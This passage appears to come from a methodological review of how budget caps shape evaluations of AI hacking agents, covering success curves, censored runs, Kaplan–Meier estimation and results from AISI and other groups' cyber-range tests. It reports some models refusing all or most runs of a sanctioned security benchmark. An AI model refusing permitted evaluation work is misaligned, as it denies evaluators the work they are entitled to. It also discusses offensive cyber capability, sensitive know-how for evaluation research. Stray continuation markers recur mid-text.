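The zero for HealthBench reflects its scoring, since only a perfect mark counted as solved and no run achieved one.

On all five benchmarks, most unsolved runs ended in repeated answers. The paper reports a share of 92–100% on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but that range matches the test without feedback. Runs in that test continued even after a correct answer, so the percentages cover all runs, not just unsolved ones. With feedback, the share on FrontierMath is about 86%.

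TerminalBench is the exception, and it is also the benchmark most like a hacking test, because the agent works at a command line over many turns. McFadyen and colleagues left their hacking tasks out of this analysis, so it does not show how newer models' hacking runs end.

Several differences besides the subject could explain the contrast with *CTFusion*. The models were newer, and the budgets were far larger, at 5 to 30 million tokens per run. Agents also could not end a run by giving up, because after each answer that did not end the run, the scaffold prompted the agent to refine it or try something else.

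The recorded reason for a run ending also depends on the type of task. An agent stuck on a mathematics problem can keep submitting the same wrong answer until the check for repetition stops it. An agent stuck on a CTF puzzle often has no flag to submit, so it repeats commands until it reaches a cap. The same behavior is then labeled "repeated answers" in one test and "cap reached" in the other. Evaluators could reduce this problem in hacking tests by flagging runs in which the agent issues the same command many times in a row.

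Stopping a run for repetition is still the evaluator's decision. The check applies only to submissions with no other commands between them, except on FrontierMath. An agent that repeated itself three times might have changed its approach on the fourth try. The evaluator should therefore log these runs separately from those the agent chose to end.

### Cases that do not fit one label

Suppose an agent is told that it has used 34 of its 40 turns, and it stops, saying that the only promising approach would take at least 15 more. The label is "gave up", but the cap caused the decision, and a larger one might have led to a different result. This differs from an agent stopping at turn 10 of 40 because it believes the puzzle is impossible. The log should therefore include the agent's stated reason, the remaining budget, and whether the agent could see that budget. The evaluator can then separately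 count agents that gave up because of the budget.

Some runs end because the agent stops to wait for a reply. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini often asked the user for confirmation, which ended the run because no user was there, even though the model had neither given up nor reached a limit. Automatically prompting the model to continue would probably have prevented many of these endings and might have raised its success rate, which was about 2.5%.

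Stalled commands can also make the recorded ending misleading. If a script takes up 50 minutes of a one-hour run and the agent then runs out of time, the log records "cap reached", but the agent had only ten minutes for everything else. The log should also record how long the command ran and whether it was still producing output, to help distinguish a slow calculation from a frozen program. Under a money cap, the same script might never trigger the limit, because the agent spends nothing on the model while it waits. Something else has to end the run, and the log may then show a technical failure instead of a cap. A timeout on individual commands reduces both problems.

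If a server crashes for reasons unrelated to the agent, the run is not evidence of the model's ability, so the evaluator should repeat it and keep the crashed run in the log. But if the agent caused the crash, by filling the disk or shutting down its own machine, a second attempt would inflate its score.

Longer runs are also more likely to hit a fault. If each turn has a 0.1% chance of a server fault, about 10% of 100-turn runs and 63% of 1,000-turn runs will fail this way. An evaluator who dropped these runs without replacing them would mostly lose long runs, and so would lose data on the hardest tasks. Saving the machine's state and the transcript at regular intervals lets a run resume from the last save before the fault.

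If an agent makes steady progress for 30 turns and a safeguard then blocks its next response, the refusal may be relevant to how safe the released product is, but it does not show whether the model could have finished the task. A larger cap would not show that either.

### How much the cap may have hidden

The share of runs that hit a cap is the largest share of results that a larger cap could have changed. In *CTFusion*, 158 attempts succeeded, a rate of 5.2%, and 1,296 reached the cost cap. With a larger cap, the success rate would have stayed at 5.2% if none of those 1,296 had succeeded and risen to 48.1% if all of them had, assuming that the other attempts ended as they did.

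EnIGMA's range of 6.2% to 60.7% overlaps with D-CIPHER's range of 4.3% to 36.4%, so the endings alone cannot show which agent would do better with more money. The top of either range is not a realistic forecast, because some of the capped runs would surely have failed anyway.

Two tests can have the same share of capped runs but differ greatly in how many of those runs would have succeeded with a larger cap. If 40 of 100 runs hit the cap, a larger one may add no successes when all 40 agents were repeating a failed command, but it may add 40 when they were all one attack step from the goal.

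The capped share can also rise when a test improves. If better software had prevented all 870 stalls in *CTFusion*, those agents would have kept working, and some would have reached the $3 cap. If all of them had, the capped share would have risen from 43% to 72%, while the number of solved puzzles stayed the same.

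## Drawing and reading the success curve

The share of runs that hit a cap shows how many results a larger cap could have changed. If the log also gives the turn or token count at which each successful run reached the goal, the evaluator can work out the score under every smaller cap. These scores form a success curve, which plots the share of runs that succeeded against the number of turns or tokens allowed per run.

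McFadyen and colleagues build the curve one run at a time. A run counts as 0 until it first succeeds and as 1 from then on, and the curve is the average over all runs. If k_i is the number of tokens that run *i* had used when it first succeeded, then

S_i(t) = 1 if k_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

S(t) = (S_1(t) + S_2(t) + … + S_N(t)) / N.

A run that never succeeds stays at 0. On a benchmark with graded scores, a run counts for the best score it has reached so far. The formula also works with turns, dollars or hours in place of tokens.

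Suppose an agent attempts one CTF puzzle ten times, with a cap of 100 turns per run. It solves the puzzle in five runs, at turns 12, 25, 40, 70 and 95, and gives up in another at turn 30. The cap cuts off the other four runs.

| Turn | Solved | Gave up | Unfinished | Success curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 20% |
| 50 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 30% |
| 75 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 40% |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 50% |

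A 50-turn cap would have given this agent a score of 30%, and the 100-turn cap gives it 50%.

The curve can never fall, because a run that has succeeded once keeps its score of 1. That suits CTF puzzles, where an agent can't lose a flag it has already submitted, but is less suitable for other tasks. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in each run, solve rates dropped on most of their benchmarks outside hacking. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

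### Reading a smaller cap from a longer run

The 30% comes from the first 50 turns of runs that were allowed 100, not from runs capped at 50, so it is correct only if the agent would have acted the same way under the smaller cap. This is reasonable to assume when the agent can't see the cap and the scaffold doesn't adjust to it. McFadyen and colleagues assume it when they compare one long run with several short ones, because they cut their long runs down to smaller budgets instead of running new ones.

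The assumption is weaker when agents can plan around the limit. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives each run 10 hours and 5 million tokens and lets the agent check at any point how much of each remains. An agent that sees 4 million tokens left may explore more widely than one that sees 400,000, so the first million tokens of such a run may be a poor guide to results under a one-million-token cap. The scaffold can cause the same problem. METR's scaffold did so by shortening command outputs more severely once half the budget was gone.

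*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when agents know their limit. The agents repaired faulty Python functions, mostly with the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B. In the main experiment, the cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. Some agents read a sentence stating the budget, some read a neutral sentence of similar length, and some read neither. Each group made 544 runs.

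| What the agent read | Runs solved |
|---|---|
| No extra sentence | 53.5% |
| A neutral sentence | 60.7% |
| A sentence stating the budget | 57.9% |

Agents told the budget did 2.8 points worse than those given the neutral sentence, but the difference could be chance. A countdown after every turn made almost no difference either. The neutral sentence raised the success rate by 7.2 points over no sentence. Without that comparison, Nabi and colleagues might have credited the budget message with a benefit that any added sentence would bring.

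These results come from small models, short tasks and very tight caps. Nabi and colleagues warn that frontier models may respond differently, and an agent has more room to ration its effort on a long hacking task. Even so, the experiment gives evaluators a reason to keep the prompt identical when they compare a curve with a real test at a smaller cap.

The success curve can also be wrong if it ignores the exact stopping rule. Nabi and colleagues' software refused to start a turn unless the remaining budget could cover the expected input plus 512 tokens of output. With a cap of 1,532 tokens, a run could therefore end with a third of its budget unspent. A curve that counts every success up to 1,532 tokens would include some that the real cap would have prevented. A curve can also undercount successes when the scaffold submits unfinished work at the cap, as SWE-agent does, because some of that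 work passes and the curve omits it.

An evaluator can check the assumption by making a few runs with a real 50-turn cap and comparing their success rate with the curve's value at turn 50.

### The slope at the cap

A curve that is still climbing steeply when the runs end suggests that a larger cap would bring more successes. McFadyen and colleagues measure this with the slope at the cap:

slope = (success at the cap − success at half the cap) / log10(2).

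The top line is the gain from the last doubling of the budget. Dividing it by log10(2), about 0.301, converts it into a gain per tenfold increase. In the ten-run example, the slope is (50 − 30) / 0.301, or about 66 percentage points per tenfold increase in turns. McFadyen and colleagues call remaining growth weak when the slope is below 1 point, a cutoff they present as a convention for describing curves, not a statistical test.

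The slope describes the end of the curve but does not predict what comes next. Adding 66 points to the example's 50% would give an impossible 116% at 1,000 turns. These ten runs could reach at most 90%, because one agent gave up.

Success curves usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each doubling of the budget takes up the same width. One chart can then show budgets from 100,000 to 50 million tokens, but the scale changes the shape of the curve. In the example, success rises by 10 points between turns 25 and 50 and by 20 points between turns 50 and 100. Both stretches add 0.4 points per turn, so the curve is straight on an ordinary axis but gets steeper on a logarithmic one. A straight line on a logarithmic axis means that each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, so each of these gains takes twice as much extra budget as the one before.

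The slope also depends on whether the budget is measured in turns or tokens. If each turn adds 500 tokens and the model re-reads the whole transcript, 100 turns use about 2.5 million tokens, and the run reaches half of that at turn 70. Four of the ten runs had succeeded by then. The slope in tokens is therefore (50 − 40) / 0.301, or about 33 points, half the slope in turns. McFadyen and colleagues' 1-point convention is for tokens, so an evaluator who applies it to turns is using a different standard.

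With few runs, the slope is very noisy because it depends only on successes in the second half of the budget. The example has two of these in ten runs. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 6% to 51%, which puts the slope between 19 and 169 points. Each late success adds 33 points to the slope, so with ten runs it is either zero or at least 33, and the 1-point convention is of no use.

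Even in a large test, a single success can change whether growth counts as weak under this convention. McFadyen and colleagues' CTF suite has 355 runs per model. One success between 25 and 50 million tokens gives a slope of 0.94 points, which counts as weak growth, while two give 1.9, which is too high to count as weak. The 355 runs cover only 71 tasks, and an evaluator learns less from five runs at one task than from one run at each of five tasks. Nabi and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole tasks when they calculate confidence intervals, so all runs at a task stay together.

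### Why a curve goes flat

A flat curve can mean that agents have stopped making progress or that the runs ended earlier than the chart suggests. Suppose the ten-run test had an official cap of 200 turns, but a time limit stopped every unfinished run at turn 100. The curve would stay at 50% from turn 100 to turn 200, so its slope at the cap would be zero. Growth would count as weak under the 1-point convention, even though four agents were still working at turn 100.

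Li, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* how to make a second cap visible. They gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 command-line tasks and plotted success against both minutes and steps. The average step took 23 seconds with the fastest model, MiniMax M3, and 141 seconds with the slowest, Hunyuan hy4, so three hours allow about 470 steps with the first and 77 with the second. To avoid drawing a false plateau, they end each model's step curve at the median number of steps it completes in three hours. They also use a dotted line for budgets that more than 20% of the model's runs never reach.

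Printing the number of unfinished runs below the axis serves the same purpose. For the ten-run example, the numbers would be 8, 6, 5 and 4 at turns 25, 50, 75 and 100. In the version with a hidden time limit, the number would drop from 4 to 0 just after turn 100 with no new successes, a clear sign of a cap.

Even a test described as uncapped may have a limit. Nabi and colleagues' uncapped agents succeeded in 73.5% of their runs, but a safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens stopped 136 of the 544 runs (25%). Without the ceiling, the success rate could have been as high as 98.5%.

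Differences between tasks can also flatten a curve. Looking at how often unfinished runs succeed helps show this. In the example, the ten runs used a total of 407 turns before the 50-turn mark and produced three successes, or one per 136 turns. In the second half they used 265 turns and produced two successes, or one per 133 turns, so the agents succeeded at about the same rate throughout.

The success curve can flatten even when no run has become less productive. For example, suppose a test is half easy tasks and half hard ones, and an agent has a 5% chance per turn of solving an easy task and a 0.5% chance of solving a hard one throughout the run. At the start, the average chance per turn is 2.75%. After 50 turns, the agent has solved 92% of the easy tasks but only 22% of the hard ones. Most of the unfinished runs are then on hard tasks, so their average chance per turn has dropped to 0.9%.

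The same problem arises in studies of task length. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) models an agent's risk of failure as constant for each minute a task would take a human. Later analyses concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the usual success curves can't support that conclusion, because a mixture of tasks with different constant risks can produce the same curve. It also shows that repeated, independent runs of the same task supply some of the missing information. Zhao's curves plot success against the time a task takes a human, not the length of a run, but the argument about mixtures applies to both. Evaluators with several runs per task can therefore draw separate curves for easy and hard tasks before concluding that an agent can make no further progress.

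### What is known about a cut-off run

When a cap stops a run at turn 100, the evaluator knows only that the AI had not succeeded by then. It might have succeeded at turn 101, at turn 5,000 or never. Statisticians call such an observation censored and handle it with methods from survival analysis, which they developed largely for medical studies that end while some patients are still alive.

The bounds work as they did for *CTFusion*. Without a cap, the success rate in the ten-run example would be between 50% (if none of the four cut-off runs succeeded) and 90% (if all four did). AISI's *More compute, more capability* likewise treats the score as a lower bound when the curve is still rising at the cap. Even if the curve is flat, the upper bound still applies, because we don't know whether the cut-off runs would have succeeded.

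Narrowing the range requires an estimate of each cut-off run's chance of success. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, define this as the share of successes one would see after restarting the run many times from the point where it stopped. If the four chances are q_1 to q_4, the expected success rate is

(5 + q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_4) / 10.

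If each cut-off run is given a 25% chance of success, the estimated success rate is 60%. Ordinary scoring sets this chance to zero. Raghu and colleagues do the same when they have no estimate, and call this pessimistic.

Leaving out the cut-off runs makes the success rate less reliable. In the example, five of the six runs that ended by themselves succeeded, which gives 83%. The same calculation gives 100% at turn 25 and 75% at turn 50, because the group of finished runs changes.

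Average solving times have a similar flaw. The five successful runs took 48 turns on average. With a cap of 50, only three of them would have succeeded, and their average would be 26 turns. The agent would look almost twice as fast because the evaluator would have stopped its slower runs.

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports how many rounds four models took to first break into a service, with 100 runs each. Claude took 4.0 rounds on average and GPT-4o-mini took 6.0. But Claude's average covers only 69 runs, because the other 31 ended before any success, mostly because of API errors. GPT-4o-mini succeeded at least once in all 100. A success curve would show how many of Claude's runs never broke in, as well as how quickly the others did, whereas the averages alone make Claude look like the better attacker.

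Two other summaries use every run. The median solving time is the point at which the curve reaches 50%, which is turn 95 in the example. The restricted mean, which counts each unsolved run as 100 turns, is 74 turns. With a cap of 50 turns, the median would be unknown, and saying so would be more accurate than reporting 26.

### Runs stopped at different points

If every run can continue to the same cap, the success curve needs no correction up to that cap, but it may if some runs stop early for outside reasons. For example, a server may fail, or an evaluator may raise the cap from 50 turns to 100 halfway through a project.

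Suppose a power failure had ended two of the four unfinished runs at turn 60. Counting both as failures gives a success rate of 50% at turn 100, but this assumes that neither would have succeeded by then. Leaving them out gives five in eight, or 62.5%, but this discards the evidence that neither run succeeded in its first 60 turns.

The Kaplan–Meier method uses each run for as long as the evaluator could observe it. At every turn where a run ends by itself, the method compares the number of endings with the number of runs under observation. Multiplying the results gives the estimated share of runs still working:

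W(t) = (1 − e_1/n_1) × (1 − e_2/n_2) × …, for all such turns up to t.

Here n_j is the number of runs under observation just before the *j*th of those turns, and e_j is the number that end at that turn because the agent succeeds or gives up. Each success at that turn adds W/n_j to the success curve, using the value of W just before the turn.

| Turn | Event | Runs observed | Share still working | Added to success |
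|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Solved | 10 | 100% | 10 points |
| 25 | Solved | 9 | 90% | 10 points |
| 30 | Gave up | 8 | 80% | – |
| 40 | Solved | 7 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60 | Power failure ends two runs | 6 | 60% | – |
| 70 | Solved | 4 | 60% | 15 points |
| 95 | Solved | 3 | 45% | 15 points |

The estimated success rate at turn 100 is 60%. After the power failure, the four runs still observed represent six, so each later success adds 15 percentage points instead of 10. In effect, the method assumes that the two lost runs would have done as well as the four that continued. Statistical software usually lists this estimate, which counts successes separately from other endings, as "Aalen–Johansen" or "cumulative incidence".

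The assumption holds only if the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to its chance of success. Raghu and colleagues note that a fixed cap on steps or computation meets this condition, while a monitor that stops runs because they look likely to fail does not. McFadyen and colleagues' check for repeated answers is closer to such a monitor, so runs it ends should not count as censored.

A money cap stops runs at different turns, and agents that print long files run out of money in fewer turns. If those agents would also have been less likely to succeed had they continued, a Kaplan–Meier estimate drawn in turns will be too high. Drawing the curve in dollars avoids this, because every run then has the same cap.

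Researchers have also used Kaplan–Meier curves to study agent behavior outside hacking. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how many steps agents take before they make a claim that ends the episode, and treats runs without such a claim by step 20 as censored. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) gives agents a version of the marshmallow test, in which they can wait for a larger reward. It adds confidence intervals using Greenwood's formula, which is standard for Kaplan–Meier curves and accounts for the shrinking number of runs. Both papers track a single kind of event, but a hacking run can end by itself in several ways.

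### Agents that give up

The most likely mistake with these methods is to treat an agent that gave up as if a cap had stopped it. Basic Kaplan–Meier software asks for one event, here success, and labels everything else as censored. Applied to the original ten runs, without the power failure, it gives

1 − (9/10 × 8/9 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5) = 54%.

The true success rate at turn 100 is 50%, because five of the ten runs had succeeded and the evaluator knows every run's status at that point. The estimate is four points too high because the software drops the run that gave up at turn 30, which amounts to assuming it would have done as well as the seven that continued. The error grows as more agents give up. If three runs had given up at turn 30 and the cap had cut off only two, the true rate would still be 50%, but the estimate would be 68%.

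Giving up, submitting a wrong final answer and refusing are competing outcomes because each rules out success in that run. Runs that reached a cap, or stopped because of an unrelated server fault, are censored.

The distinction matters because agents often stop long before their time runs out. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), human testers kept reporting weaknesses throughout their allotted time, while most agents stopped early on their own. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours. A longer time limit would not have changed those runs, so marking them as censored would wrongly imply that the agents might have found more with extra time.

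The 54% is a poor estimate of how often agents would succeed if the scaffold told them to continue. An agent that gives up has often run out of ideas, so it probably has a worse chance of success than the agents still working. A better test is to change the scaffold, as Li and colleagues did. Their scaffold checks each claim of completion and resumes the run if the work is incomplete.

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) applies the full method to mathematics questions. It treats correct and incorrect answers as competing outcomes and responses that reach the token limit as censored. On one number theory question, a model answered correctly after 1,478 tokens in one attempt, answered incorrectly after 3,032 in another, and was still calculating at the 4,096-token limit in a third. Jiang and colleagues use many such responses to estimate the chances that a new response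 will be right, wrong or unfinished at any budget up to the limit. They make no estimates beyond the limit, where they have no data.

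## What larger budgets have revealed, and where they add little

A success curve ends at the cap, so evaluators need longer runs to see what happens beyond it. Several groups ran them in 2026, and most found that hacking agents kept solving tasks well past the usual limits. Other studies found little benefit from extra budget, though two of them never gave agents a large one.

### The study by AISI and Irregular

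In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published the results of a joint test. Each ran frontier models on a subset of its own private hacking tasks, with unusually large caps of 50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI used compaction, and Irregular used a similar method. Some of the models dated from November 2025, and the others were older.

Success rose with the budget for both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more and were still improving at the highest budgets. AISI estimates that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as hacking tests typically allow. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In a suite of 71 tasks, that would be about six tasks that agents did not solve with 10 million tokens but did solve with 50 million.

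AISI's success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. If *g* is the gain per doubling, the success rate at budget *B* is

*S*(*B*) = *S*(*B*₀) + *g* · log₂(*B*/*B*₀),

where *B*₀ is any smaller budget in the tested range. To show what is at stake, AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the line continued, the same model would need about 2.4 billion tokens per run to reach 60%. AISI's most expensive runs cost just under $60 at 50 million tokens, so at the same price per token a run of that length could cost nearly $2,900.

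The tasks may partly explain this pattern. AISI later analysed 78 CTF tasks and recorded the fewest tokens that any of 11 frontier models had needed to solve each one. This minimum grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took an agent thousands of tokens, and a one-hour task took millions. If a suite has equal numbers of tasks that take people one to two, two to four and four to eight hours, each doubling of the token budget puts about the same number of new tasks within reach, and success rises in a straight line when the budget is plotted on a logarithmic axis. A suite of only short puzzles would flatten early for any model that can solve them.

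AISI warns that individual tasks vary widely around this trend. The data also leave out any task that needed more tokens than the longest run allowed, so the longest tasks may need more tokens than the trend suggests.

AISI lists several limits of the joint study. The study covers only hacking, and METR's results suggest the same growth may not hold for all software engineering tasks. The researchers had enough runs to show that success rises with the budget, but too few to measure the success rates precisely, so the curves and their flat stretches could shift with more data. They also couldn't separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. However, older and newer models used the same type of scaffold, so the scaffold alone can't explain why the newer ones gained more.

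### Ten models on 71 puzzles

McFadyen and colleagues compared ten models on AISI's suite of 71 CTF tasks, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). The scaffold showed agents whether they had solved the task, but gave no hints about partial progress. All ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens.

This confirmation of the earlier result is not fully independent, because the CTF data came from AISI's previous work, including the study with Irregular. The standard for "still improving" is also low, since two late successes in 355 runs meet it. The result therefore shows that every model was still gaining, though some may have had little left to gain. AISI has since reported that the latest models score even higher on these tasks with budgets above 100 million tokens.

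McFadyen and colleagues also examined what newer models do better. They call a task unlocked when a model solves it in at least two of its five runs, which excludes most lucky successes. They then measured three things:

| Measure | Definition | Newest model compared with oldest on the CTF tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Share of all tasks that the model unlocks | 49 points higher |
| Reliability | Share of runs that succeed on unlocked tasks | 22 points higher |
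| Efficiency | Output tokens in a typical successful run on an unlocked task | About 75% fewer |

The last column follows from trend lines that McFadyen and colleagues fitted across all ten models, for a task of average difficulty. The 75% is converted from their logarithmic scale.

To see how these measures affect a score, suppose a test has ten tasks and gives a model five runs at each. An older model solves four of the tasks, each in three of its five runs, which gives 12 successes in 50 runs, or 24%. A newer model solves six tasks, each in four of its five runs, which gives 24 successes, or 48%. With only the wider reach, the newer model would have scored 36%, and with only the better reliability, 32%. Efficiency doesn't affect either score if the cap is generous, but under a tight cap, a model that needs fewer tokens will complete more of its runs successfully before being cut off.

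McFadyen and colleagues credit progress across the six benchmarks in this analysis mainly to reach and reliability, because efficiency improved on only four. All three measures improved on the hacking (CTF) tasks, and the gains in reach and reliability were largest on the harder tasks.

The efficiency gain may be even larger in total tokens. If each turn produces the same amount of output, an agent that needs a quarter of the output needs a quarter of the turns and, without compaction, only about a sixteenth of the total tokens. In a test with a small token budget, some of the apparent growth in ability could therefore come from newer models finishing sooner.

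These estimates compare models with one another. To measure what a single model gains from a larger budget, McFadyen and colleagues calculated how steeply each model's curve climbs once the model has begun to solve tasks. On the CTF tasks, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens. The ranking of models by steepness almost matched their ranking by release date, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 is a perfect match).

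### The Last Ones

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its cyber range with 32 attack steps. For *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), AISI gave agents up to 100 million tokens per run. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the whole range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps.

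AISI later reported that no model it tested finished the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, none would have finished, and only the average number of steps would have shown any progress.

In these curves, AISI averaged 15 runs each for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex up to 10 million tokens, but only five from there to 100 million. A curve can therefore jump or dip at 10 million tokens just because the group of runs has changed. An evaluator can avoid this by drawing a separate curve for the five long runs and comparing their scores at 10 and 100 million tokens.

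McFadyen and colleagues analyzed five models on this range, with five runs each. Three were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, leveled off early and appeared to have reached the limit of its ability. The newest, Mythos Preview, leveled off close to the top, probably because little of the range remained.

If four of five runs complete all 32 steps and the fifth gets stuck after 16, the average is 90%, and only further progress in the fifth run can raise it. A stronger model can therefore have a flatter curve than a weaker one. The slope alone would not distinguish Mythos Preview from Sonnet 4.5, so readers also need the height of the curve.

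With only five runs, one extra step in a single run can decide whether a model counts as still improving. That step raises the average by 0.6 points. If it comes in the last doubling of the budget, from 50 to 100 million tokens, the slope is about 2 points per tenfold increase, twice McFadyen and colleagues' threshold for weak growth. A model therefore counts as leveling off only if none of its five runs completed another step in that range.

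AISI's April evaluation found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. This seems to conflict with the report by McFadyen and colleagues, but they tested a newer version. That version was the first model to complete both The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, an AISI range that includes industrial control systems. The earlier version had failed Cooling Tower after getting stuck in the ordinary office network, so AISI pointed out that the failure did not show it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

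In its work on time horizons, the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that performance on its ranges would probably keep improving beyond a budget of 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

### Sweeps from the second half of 2026

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, needs budgets of about this size even for much newer models. It simulates a company network with stronger defenses and no deliberately planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 73.1 million tokens, 15.4 hours and $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault ended one more.

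With a cap of 50 million tokens, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes would have counted as failures. A 24-hour time limit would have cut off at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes, but probably far fewer of GPT-6.2 Astra's. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security reports that, according to AISI, bigger budgets could improve the results. That matters mainly for GPT-5.6 Sol, since the two Astra models had no failures.

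The range was also easier than AISI had intended. A setup error let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines, and no human defenders were watching. A corrected version might take more tokens to complete.

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran a set of models on 39 Cybench tasks, three times each, with a cap of only $2.10 per run. They did not tell the agents about the cap, so they could reasonably read the scores at smaller budgets from the same runs. The open model DeepSeek v4 Flash succeeded in 86.4% of its 117 runs with the full $2.10 and would have succeeded in 76.1% with a cap of $0.80, a difference of about 12 runs.

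GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of tasks and had found most of its flags before the lower cap. It averaged 21 tool calls per run, compared with 145 for DeepSeek v4 Flash. A larger budget could hardly have helped GPT-5.5, because it had so few tasks left to solve. By late 2026, a flat curve on Cybench may therefore reflect the benchmark's age more than the value of longer runs.

Some models in the same test would have flat or nearly flat success curves at any cap, but only because their safeguards led them to refuse runs. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs before making a tool call and scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 and scored 9.4%.

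Kassianik and colleagues also tested defensive work, in which agents searched a company's security logs to answer 31 questions about past attacks. When they doubled the cap for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 per question, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. It made only 11% more tool calls (4,938, up from 4,450), which suggests that most runs had ended on their own before reaching the lower cap.

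Other models did better with less searching. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% with 603 tool calls, and the strongest models came close to their best scores within about 20 calls per question. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that success in this kind of investigation depends more on choosing searches well than on budget size. However, they doubled the cap for only one model, and some models could answer many questions from memory because the dataset is old and public.

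### CyberGym's case for 100 steps

In CyberGym, Wang and colleagues make the best-known argument for a modest cap in hacking tests. They defend their 100-step limit with a plot of when Claude Sonnet 4's runs ended. Most successes came between steps 20 and 80, with a peak between 20 and 50, and nearly half of all runs failed near the limit. They conclude that the limit lets agents complete most solvable tasks and saves money on the rest.

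The plot can't support the claim about solvable tasks, because runs were stopped at step 100 and any later successes would be missing. If another group of tasks needed 150 steps, its runs would appear among the failures near the limit. The same reasoning would also have justified a limit of 50 steps, since the plot would still have shown a peak between steps 20 and 50 and a large group of unfinished runs. An evaluator who accepted that limit would have missed the successes between steps 50 and 80.

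The success rate among runs that are still going is more useful than the raw count of late successes. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9% of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, or about 270. Suppose that 700 runs ended without success between steps 80 and 100, that 600 of those reached the limit, and that the success rate per step stayed the same afterward. If five runs had succeeded in those last 20 steps, another 100 steps would add about 21 successes and raise the score by 1.4 points. If 30 had succeeded, the extra steps would add about 114 successes and raise it by 7.5 points. Most of the 270 successes could still fall between steps 20 and 80 in both cases.

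Wang and colleagues may well be right about the model they tested. It dates from May 2025 and predates the models that gained most in the study by AISI and Irregular. But 100 turns amount to only about 2.5 million tokens, the bottom of the range AISI has used for CTF tasks. CyberGym's plot therefore doesn't show what happens between 10 and 50 million tokens, where AISI found its late solutions.

### More agents in CTFExplorer

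Rani, Milner and colleagues (2026), in *CTFExplorer*, argue more directly that larger budgets do not reliably help. Their benchmark places 40 vulnerable web services in one environment and leaves the system to find and attack them. A chain of agents works on each service. When one agent uses up its budget or gets stuck, a supervisor summarizes the work and starts another. Rani and colleagues tried three settings, from many cheap agents to a few expensive ones:

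| Model | Budget per agent | Maximum agents per service | Average spent per service | Services solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $0.15 | 10 | $1.90 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | $0.30 | 7 | $1.40 | 22 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.00 | 4 | $1.70 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $0.15 | 10 | $4.58 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $0.30 | 7 | $4.52 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $1.00 | 4 | $5.51 | 15 |

Rani and colleagues conclude from these results that success doesn't rise steadily with the budget or the number of agents. The nominal maximum per service grew from $1.50 to $4.00 across the settings, but an agent could ask for more money up to four times, so these figures were not firm caps. Actual spending followed a different pattern, with GPT-5.2 spending the most under the smallest nominal budget. Across each model's three settings, the number of solved services never fell as actual spending rose. Three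 settings are too few to establish a trend, but the table gives little support for the claim that extra spending is useless.

Rani and colleagues also found that failed attempts used far more agents than successful ones. In the cheapest setting, GPT-5.2 used an average of 1.2 agents on solved services and 8.1 on unsolved ones. Some gap is inevitable because work on a service stops when an agent finds the flag, but otherwise continues until it reaches a limit or the system gives up. The gap doesn't show that the extra agents caused the failures or that they never helped.

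In the main experiment, GPT-5.2 submitted only 7 correct flags out of 40, yet the budget comparison lists 22 to 25 solved services. The comparison probably uses a looser definition of "solved", which makes its figures hard to compare with ordinary CTF scores.

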